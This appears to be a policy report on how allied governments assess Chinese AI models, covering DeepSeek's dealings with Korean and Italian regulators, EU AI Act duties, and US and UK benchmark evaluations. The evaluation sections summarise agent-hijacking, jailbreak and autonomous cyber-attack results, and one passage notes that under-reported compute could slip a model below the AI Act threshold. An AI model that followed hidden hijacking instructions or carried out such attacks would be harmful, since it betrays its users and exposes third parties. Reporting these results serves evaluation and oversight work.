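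Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, think DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea because the regulator there had more power to hurt the company and better means of holding it to account, and because DeepSeek wanted the Korean market more. A reputation for tough enforcement can't be the whole explanation, since both the Korean commission and Italy's Garante had one. The commission had ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. The Garante had blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024.

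Timing probably mattered as well. The Garante's letter arrived the day after Nvidia's shares crashed, when DeepSeek was restricting new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. DeepSeek answered within a day, which left little time to take advice on European law. It took ten days to answer the Korean commission, and by then it had seen how the Garante reacted to a refusal. The commission also gave DeepSeek the option of suspending downloads, fixing the problems and returning. In Italy it faced an immediate ban, though it is hard to see what the Garante could have negotiated with a company that denied being subject to the law.

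A second Italian case suggests that DeepSeek had some interest in Italy. In April 2025 the country's competition authority opened proceedings over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its models make things up. DeepSeek attended a hearing in September, answered written questions, and agreed to show warnings in Italian and translate its terms of use. AGCM (2025), the authority's decision, describes the translation as the first national version of DeepSeek's site in the world. The authority closed the case in December without finding an infringement.

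DeepSeek also told the competition authority that people in Italy had been able to use its web chatbot since 2 November 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim that it had never entered the Italian market. It said only that it trained on several datasets publicly available online. The Garante had asked about training data eight months earlier, and the answer is too general for a government to learn much from it. Adding a banner and a translation takes little work, but changing how DeepSeek stored data, which the Garante objected to, would take much more. That difference may explain DeepSeek's behaviour as much as the choice of country does.

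Other European privacy regulators had mixed results. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so each national authority could act alone instead of leaving the case to a lead regulator. Ireland asked for information on 29 January 2025, and a year later Christakis and Raj found no public record of what followed. Under pressure from the Greek authority, DeepSeek named a Vienna firm, Prighter, as its GDPR representative in May 2025. That month, Berlin's commissioner asked DeepSeek to make its data flows lawful or remove its app from German stores. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both left it in their stores.

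### What other agencies checked

South Korea's National Intelligence Service published its own findings on 9 February 2025, including that DeepSeek's app collected keyboard patterns that could identify a person. DeepSeek later told the privacy commission that it had never collected such data and had written that clause of its privacy policy before deciding what to collect. If that is true, an agency that relied on the policy alone would have reported a practice that did not exist.

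The intelligence service also asked the chatbot the same questions in different languages. It said kimchi came from Korea when asked in Korean, and from China when asked in Chinese. Anyone can repeat this test, though a few chosen questions can't show how often the answers depend on the language.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau ran more systematic tests, publishing results in November 2025 for five Chinese AI apps checked against 15 security indicators, such as whether an app asked for a user's location or collected details about the device. DeepSeek failed eight, fewer than any of the other four, while Alibaba's Tongyi failed 11. The bureau also reported that the apps gave Beijing's position on Taiwan's status and could produce code for cyberattacks. The last finding is about capability, but it is of little use without a comparison with other models, since many can write some attack code.

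The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning about DeepSeek in July 2025, and the government barred public bodies from using the company's services. The agency cited weak data protection, the kinds of data DeepSeek collected, and Chinese laws that can require companies to help the state. It exempted open models that an organisation runs on its own machines without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

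That exemption reflects a difference between the findings. The Korean finding about Volcano Engine applies only to the hosted service, because a ministry that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers sends nothing to China. But censorship can carry over to the downloaded model, because a developer can train it into the weights. A ministry therefore needs to test the version it plans to use.

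Christakis and Raj list Australia, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark among the other countries that restricted DeepSeek on government devices. These governments were mainly worried about Chinese access to data, and they do not appear to have published tests of the model to support their decisions. No published check by an allied agency measured how far DeepSeek trailed American developers. CAISI in Washington later tested capability as well as security and censorship.

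### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act goes further than privacy law by letting the European Commission's AI Office ask about the model itself. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* points out that the Act can also apply to an AI system run outside the EU if people use its output inside the EU. A developer would therefore find it harder to give the answer DeepSeek gave the Garante.

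Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties depend on whether its model is open and whether the model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
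| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

A model counts as open under the Act only if its licence lets people freely use, change and share it, so publishing the weights is not always enough.

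The technical documentation would be the most valuable part for an allied government. It must include the computing power used in training and the training time, figures that outsiders had to reconstruct for DeepSeek-V3. But under the exemption, the developer of an open model doesn't have to prepare it unless the model poses systemic risk.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, and the extra training for R1 added little, so both models were below it. The European Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but the Commission relies on the developer's own compute figure, which it cannot easily check. If a company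 trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported only half of its training tokens, the model would appear to be below the threshold.

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before offering its model there, unless the open-model exemption applies, so that the AI Office has someone within reach. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation and answers the AI Office's requests. If it believes the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must stop representing the developer and tell the office why. Prighter's appointment under the GDPR does not fill this role.

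The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market, such as V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model, demand changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

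### Have Chinese developers engaged with it?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor discussed compliance informally with the office.

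The news site Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's requests, but that the Commission had not named them. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission has named only OpenAI and Anthropic. It is therefore unknown whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba received a request, and whether the Chinese recipients had to answer questions about safety or only about copyright. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law.

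The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer, and none appears to have announced joining since. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly named a representative under the AI Act either, though some may not need one because of the open-model exemption.

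The Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In May 2026 it still depended on American companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* explained. The Commission can test most Chinese models without permission because it can download their weights. For a hosted model such as Qwen4-Max, it could use the Act to demand access.

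### How much leverage does a market give?

South Korea's case is good evidence that an ally can get answers from DeepSeek without US help. DeepSeek handed over documents and changed its service because it wanted to return to the app stores. The Greek and Italian competition cases suggest that European regulators can also get some cooperation, at least when their requests are easy to meet.

Christakis and Raj are less hopeful, concluding that a company can grow worldwide while treating Western markets as optional. They report that DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, even though its share of Western markets stayed low. DeepSeek gave up its Italian app within a day of the Garante's letter. A developer that leaves a market loses its reason to answer further questions there, so a regulator that carries out its threat may learn less.

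Open weights weaken the threat further. If DeepSeek withdrew from Europe, European companies could keep running the models they had already downloaded, and others could download copies from servers elsewhere. The Commission could order DeepSeek to withdraw a model, but it couldn't recall the copies. It could still regulate European companies that build products on the model, but those companies know only what DeepSeek has published about how it trained the model.

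The objection applies less to companies that sell access to their models. Alibaba also sells goods and cloud computing in Europe, so it would lose customers by leaving, and a fine based on its worldwide turnover could be very large. If Chinese developers keep more of their best models on their own servers, allied testers will have fewer weights to download, but regulators will have more leverage over the companies.

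Even a full answer to the AI Office might not reach other allies. The Act requires officials to protect confidential business information, and Britain, Japan and Australia are outside the EU. Unless these countries and the EU agree on a way to share the information, each country would have to question the developers under its own laws.

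## The US government's tests of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, published four reports on its tests of six Chinese models. All six were open-weight, so CAISI didn't need the developers' help. Allies outside the EU cannot use the AI Act to question Chinese developers, but they can read these reports.

| Model | Developer | Released | CAISI's report | Time between |
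|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 days |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about six weeks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | a month at most |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |

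CAISI published its results for R1 more than eight months after the model's release, by which time DeepSeek had released two newer models. Since then, CAISI has published results about a month after a model's release. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report on Huxiu. That would allow time for some standard tests but hardly for a report like the one on GLM-5.2, which CAISI finished on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published nine days later (CAISI, 2026).

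### What CAISI found

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first report. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, and its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two models' scores were less than one percentage point apart.

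The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

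The second report covered Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 40.0% of Cybench, the same as V3.1, but scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. CAISI also asked it politically sensitive questions. On average, its answers in Chinese agreed with 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, its answers in English with 7%, and its answers in Spanish and Arabic with very few.

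The two reports from 2026 share most of their benchmarks. The American models in this table are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
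| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 74% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |

The Chinese models matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, to within about a point, but scored well below it in hacking and on PortBench. V4's hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from part of the test.

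CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. CAISI judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored far below the best American models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

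GLM-5.2 had better defences than earlier Chinese models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of them.

### How scores become months

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of exams. Item response theory assumes that each student has an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. On the scale it uses for its charts, a model's chance of solving a task is:

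chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

If a model's ability equals the difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. Each 400 points of ability above the difficulty multiplies the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by ten. A 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which gives odds of 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance.

CAISI (2026) gave V4 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. Those scores imply that on a task V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. The same difference in ability is harder to see on easier tasks. If V4 solves a task 90% of the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 97% of the time. Benchmarks that every leading model nearly completes, like most of the mathematics ones, are therefore a poor way to tell which model is better.

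To convert score differences into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It keeps only frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country, and fits a straight line for each country. A Chinese model's lag is how long before its release the American line reached the same score. For V4 this came to about eight months. CAISI also noted that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

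If GPT-5 had about 800 points and the American frontier rose to GPT-5.5's 1,260 over eight months, it gained roughly 58 points a month. The margin of error on V4's score was 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress. Statistical error in the score is therefore a minor problem for the eight-month estimate, and CAISI's choice of tasks is a bigger concern.

V4 was eight months behind in May and GLM-5.2 was level with a six-month-old model in July, but the two analyses used different tasks, so it is hard to say whether the gap narrowed. CAISI's May analysis gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning, where V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 percentage points. The 15 benchmarks behind the July analysis include no abstract reasoning. Omitting it would have shortened the measured lag even if no Chinese model had improved. On PortBench, the software test that CAISI keeps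 private, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4.

The method also summarizes each model's ability as a single score. That works well if models are about equally good at every subject. Chinese models are much better at mathematics than at hacking, so their overall score depends heavily on how much weight each subject gets. A cyber agency and a university could reasonably choose different weights and would then get different lags from the same results.

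### What private tests add and cost

CAISI wrote PortBench itself and doesn't publish the tasks, in order to prevent contamination, in which a model was trained on a benchmark's questions or answers and can score well by reproducing them. Even a developer that doesn't cheat may tune a model for the well-known benchmarks it expects to advertise. Both problems are unlikely with a test the developer has never seen.

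GLM-5.2 was only six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench is consistent with the suspicion that developers train for the public test, but doesn't prove it. PortBench may be harder, or it may require a different skill, such as keeping track of a whole program instead of repairing one fault.

Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations because they can't read the tasks. They also can't check the scoring for mistakes or judge whether the work resembles anything their own government needs. In May, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench. That would help, though publishing the tasks as well could put them in future models' training data.

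CAISI took two precautions that make its results easier to trust. It says it chose the benchmarks for its V4 report before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, which suggests it had set the model up properly. To check its setup of GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores.

### Why other measures disagree

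DeepSeek's figures make V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests that same month put V4 eight months behind. CAISI reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score, so the disagreement is mostly about which tasks to count. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, and V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out. Some American officials and companies attribute such uneven results to distillation.

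Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

In The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by their combined score on a set of tests, showed a fairly constant one. Both can be right, because CAISI's method counts a rise from 90% to 97% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 76%, so a steady gap in percentages can become a growing gap in points. The two also use different tests.

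Some differences in scores come from test settings. CAISI says that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions to the model, the software it runs the model in and its limit on how much text the model may process. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so a ministry that left it out might have underrated the model. For the capability tests, CAISI also used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without the filters on the public versions. This is the right choice for measuring what American companies can build, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer in Britain or Japan can use.

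Other measures express the gap as a percentage rather than in months. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) had reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June. These percentages depend on how hard the test is. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 4% lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 47% lower on PortBench, and neither figure measures how long Z.ai would need to catch up.

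Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% on a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Like chess ratings, the scores have an arbitrary zero point, so expressing the lead as a percentage makes little sense. If the leader had about 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. That is useful for someone choosing a chatbot, but it isn't evidence about hacking or long programming jobs, because few voters test those.

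Estimates of the lag that combine many tests are closer to CAISI's. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. The British AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks alone had fallen to about four months in some cases by July, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*.

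The largest recent figure for the lag is nine months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) discussed in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* how export controls and a crackdown on distillation could slow Chinese developers. The nine months is a projection that starts from an estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, so it doesn't show that the lag has already grown.

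Ahmed also reports an estimate by Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate only makes sense as a distance along a trend, such as how long American models took to improve from GLM-5.3's level to that of Opus 5.5, because the two models came out only a month apart, in August and September. The same article gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%. Less than two months earlier, newspapers were reporting a gap of 3%.

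The measured Chinese lag also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, but its July results included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Including unreleased models lengthens the lag because it puts the American frontier further ahead. If American companies held back their best models for longer, a lag based on public releases would shrink without any Chinese progress.

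Because of these differences, an allied government can use an estimate of the lag only if it comes with the source, the subjects tested and the date, as in "eight months behind on CAISI's five subjects in April 2026". "Eight months behind" is not useful without those details, and "3% behind" is even less useful.

### Measurements and perceptions

The size of the lag became more important politically in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies could slow AI development by no more than their lead over China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, but they seemed to assume that a larger lead was always better.

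Qian argues that beliefs about Chinese progress don't follow the test results. Evaluations over the previous year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people kept saying China was catching up or about to win. She thinks they confused the models' abilities with other Chinese strengths, such as engineers, electricity, data and the popularity of open-weight models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. She also says people mistake government plans for achievements and a few famous returning scientists for a general trend. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

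Her explanation is mainly psychological. She argues that people who fear losing a race notice evidence that they are losing it. This is persuasive for the six-month lag, which people use to support opposite policies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. 80,000 Hours starts from nearly the same number but argues that China is keeping up only with American help, so fear of China should not rule out a slowdown.

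Some of the change in perceptions followed evidence. Many people in Washington believed that the US had a two-year lead, and DeepSeek's R1 disproved this. The British estimate for cyber tasks has also fallen. That measurement gave ministers a reason to worry more about Chinese hacking tools during 2026, but it did not show that China was about to lead in everything.

House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House committee on China, makes a stronger claim than its main example supports. It says that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The example is an American company's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier, but a five-month lead is not very different from a six-month one. The better reason for concern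 is that anyone can download Z.ai's model, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its abilities.

The committees also say that NIST called Z.ai's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model "released to date". CAISI's July report made almost the same claim about GLM-5.2, but qualified it with "probably" and made it only as of the model's release in June. Readers can't tell whether the committees are repeating that finding without its qualifications or relying on a newer one about GLM-5.3. The committees received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so they may know of results that allied parliaments have not seen.

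### Who decides what CAISI publishes

The Trump administration used the first report as publicity for American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. DeepSeek was far behind in hacking and in resisting jailbreaks, but not in general knowledge. The press release also said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, based on a comparison with one American model that did similar work for 35% less on average. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda.

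The later reports are some evidence against bias in the tests themselves. CAISI found V4 cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It also reported that Kimi beat GPT-5 in mathematics and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. An office that wanted only to embarrass Chinese developers could have left these results out. The greater risk is that officials decide which reports the public sees, because readers have no way to notice missing results.

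CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, described the changes in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported Fall's departure. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Khanna wrote in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him, so the letter is a weak source on why Fall left.

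Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He didn't say in the letter whether the blocked assessments covered Chinese models, American models or both. The difference matters because an ally could repeat the tests on open-weight models but not on withheld ones.

His other complaint was that CAISI no longer publishes results on censorship and propaganda. He relied on Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, but CAISI's reports support the claim. The first two cover censorship, while those on V4 and GLM-5.2 don't mention it. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told CAISI to research the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", so the centre may have continued the tests and kept the results private.

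Khanna asked for a reply by 1 September. If the department has sent one, its explanation of the blocked reports would matter most to allies. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said in the same story, which PBS News also carried as *AP sources* (2026), that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House gave no specific answers about the centre at the time.

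According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre about six months before October. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. If the dates are right, the reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 came out after Lutnick's invitation, so White House involvement did not by itself stop publication.

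Supporters of the move think that a centre closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House might want to publicise poor results for Chinese models and keep quiet about good ones, or publicise good results to win support for tighter export controls. It might also have good security reasons not to publish details of which attacks a free model can carry out.

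### What allies lose and what they can repeat

CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of a Chinese model since July, when the GLM-5.2 report and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba have all released newer models. Allied governments therefore have no published US government assessment of these companies' current models, and have to rely on their own tests, private firms or whatever the US chooses to share.

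An allied government can repeat most of CAISI's work on open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented cloud servers without contacting Z.ai. Eight of the nine main capability benchmarks in its July report are public, and it used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, for much of the testing. A Japanese or Australian team with suitable servers could give GLM-5.3 the same tasks and limits. If the team's results for GLM-5.2 matched CAISI's, it could have some confidence in its results for newer models.

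The ninth benchmark, PortBench, showed the clearest gap between Chinese and American models in software engineering, but it is private, so an ally would have to ask CAISI for it. The hijacking and biology tests are also private. Allies could write their own tests, which might be better for them because a developer that had somehow learned CAISI's questions would still not know the allies' own. To see a trend, they would also have to run their tests on older models.

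Access to American models is a bigger obstacle. An ally can buy access to the public versions, but CAISI tested the leading ones without their outer filters, and Mythos Preview was never on general sale. If an ally tested GPT-5.5 with its filters on, the model might refuse some hacking tasks that GLM-5.2 would attempt, and the ally would underestimate the Chinese lag in cyber. The ally could use CAISI's July results as a fixed reference, but these will become outdated as American models improve.

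Censorship tests are easier to replace because they don't need an American model for comparison. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, but not in Japanese, Korean or German. The large difference between the model's English and Chinese answers shows that results in one language don't reliably predict results in another. The governments of Japan, South Korea and Germany would therefore have had to run this test themselves when considering a Chinese model, even if CAISI had kept publishing.

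## The British and American test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published a report on its hacking abilities on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. CAISI's reports on the previous three Chinese models had each taken about a month.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 as a hosted model | 0 |
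| 17 July | Share prices fall in Asia and the United States | 1 |
| By 20 July | UK AISI publishes a study of earlier open-weight models | 4 at most |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish their joint report on K3 | 7 |
| 26 July | Moonshot releases K3's weights | 10 |
| 12 August | The institutes update their report | 27 |

Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) dates their release to 26 July and puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes.

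The current version of the joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is marked as updated on 12 August, with no explanation of what changed. Its main figures match those in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which covered the original version in July. It still describes the weights as "slated" for release, although they had come out 17 days before the update. The institutes evidently didn't use the update to add a test of the downloaded model.

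### Did the institutes have early access?

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. AISI lists two joint "pre-deployment" evaluations from later that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The joint report on K3 mentions no access before 16 July.

UK AISI's study of open-weight models suggests that the institute had no early access to K3. In the study, published between 16 and 20 July, the institute wrote that it intended to test K3 "once its weights are publicly released". It would have had no reason to wait if Moonshot had already given it a copy. The British and American institutes therefore probably started testing when everyone else did and used a hosted version of the model, though they don't say whose servers it ran on.

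The British and American institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not explain what these were. They may have wanted to keep their test questions secret, since a host can log every question it receives. UK AISI had given 70 of its own short hacking tasks to two earlier Chinese models, which it ran on servers that did not belong to the models' developers. The joint report contains no results from those tasks for K3. The institutes relied mainly on a public test, which would reveal little to Moonshot, K3's developer.

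But secrecy doesn't explain everything, because the testers also ran a British simulation of a company network ten times, using up to 100 million tokens each time. Whoever hosted the model could have recorded every attempt. The volume also makes a tight usage limit a less likely explanation, although a newly launched service might have been too slow or unreliable for a full set of tests.

### What the tests found

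The public test was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which has one task for each of 41 Chrome flaws. CAISI had already used it on GLM-5.2. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Models earn partial credit for progress towards that, so a score of 32% doesn't mean that K3 produced working attacks for a third of the flaws.

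UK AISI's simulation, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to find the path on its own.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
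| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was therefore better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June, and much worse than the best American models. Moonshot had claimed that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks that included coding. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, below the 40.7% that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5 in its report on GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 was by then about three months old.

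Small differences between these scores warrant some caution. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench six days before the joint report scored it at 24%. Neither report explains the discrepancy, which could come from the test settings or from chance. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than this discrepancy, but not large enough to establish a trend.

Such noise is too small to explain the 44-point gap to the American models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the institutes did not name these models. The highest score CAISI had published until then was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the American models' 76% average presumably came from newer models or more generous settings. An ally that wanted to repeat the comparison would have to ask the institutes which models and settings they used.

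The institutes also placed K3 on CAISI's chart of ability over time. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates came from more tasks in more areas of hacking. A model assessed only on ExploitBench would appear too low on the chart if it was bad at browser flaws but good at everything else. The report therefore shows a wider margin of error for K3.

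### One success in ten

K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. Four closed models had already completed the simulation, and the two most reliable had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

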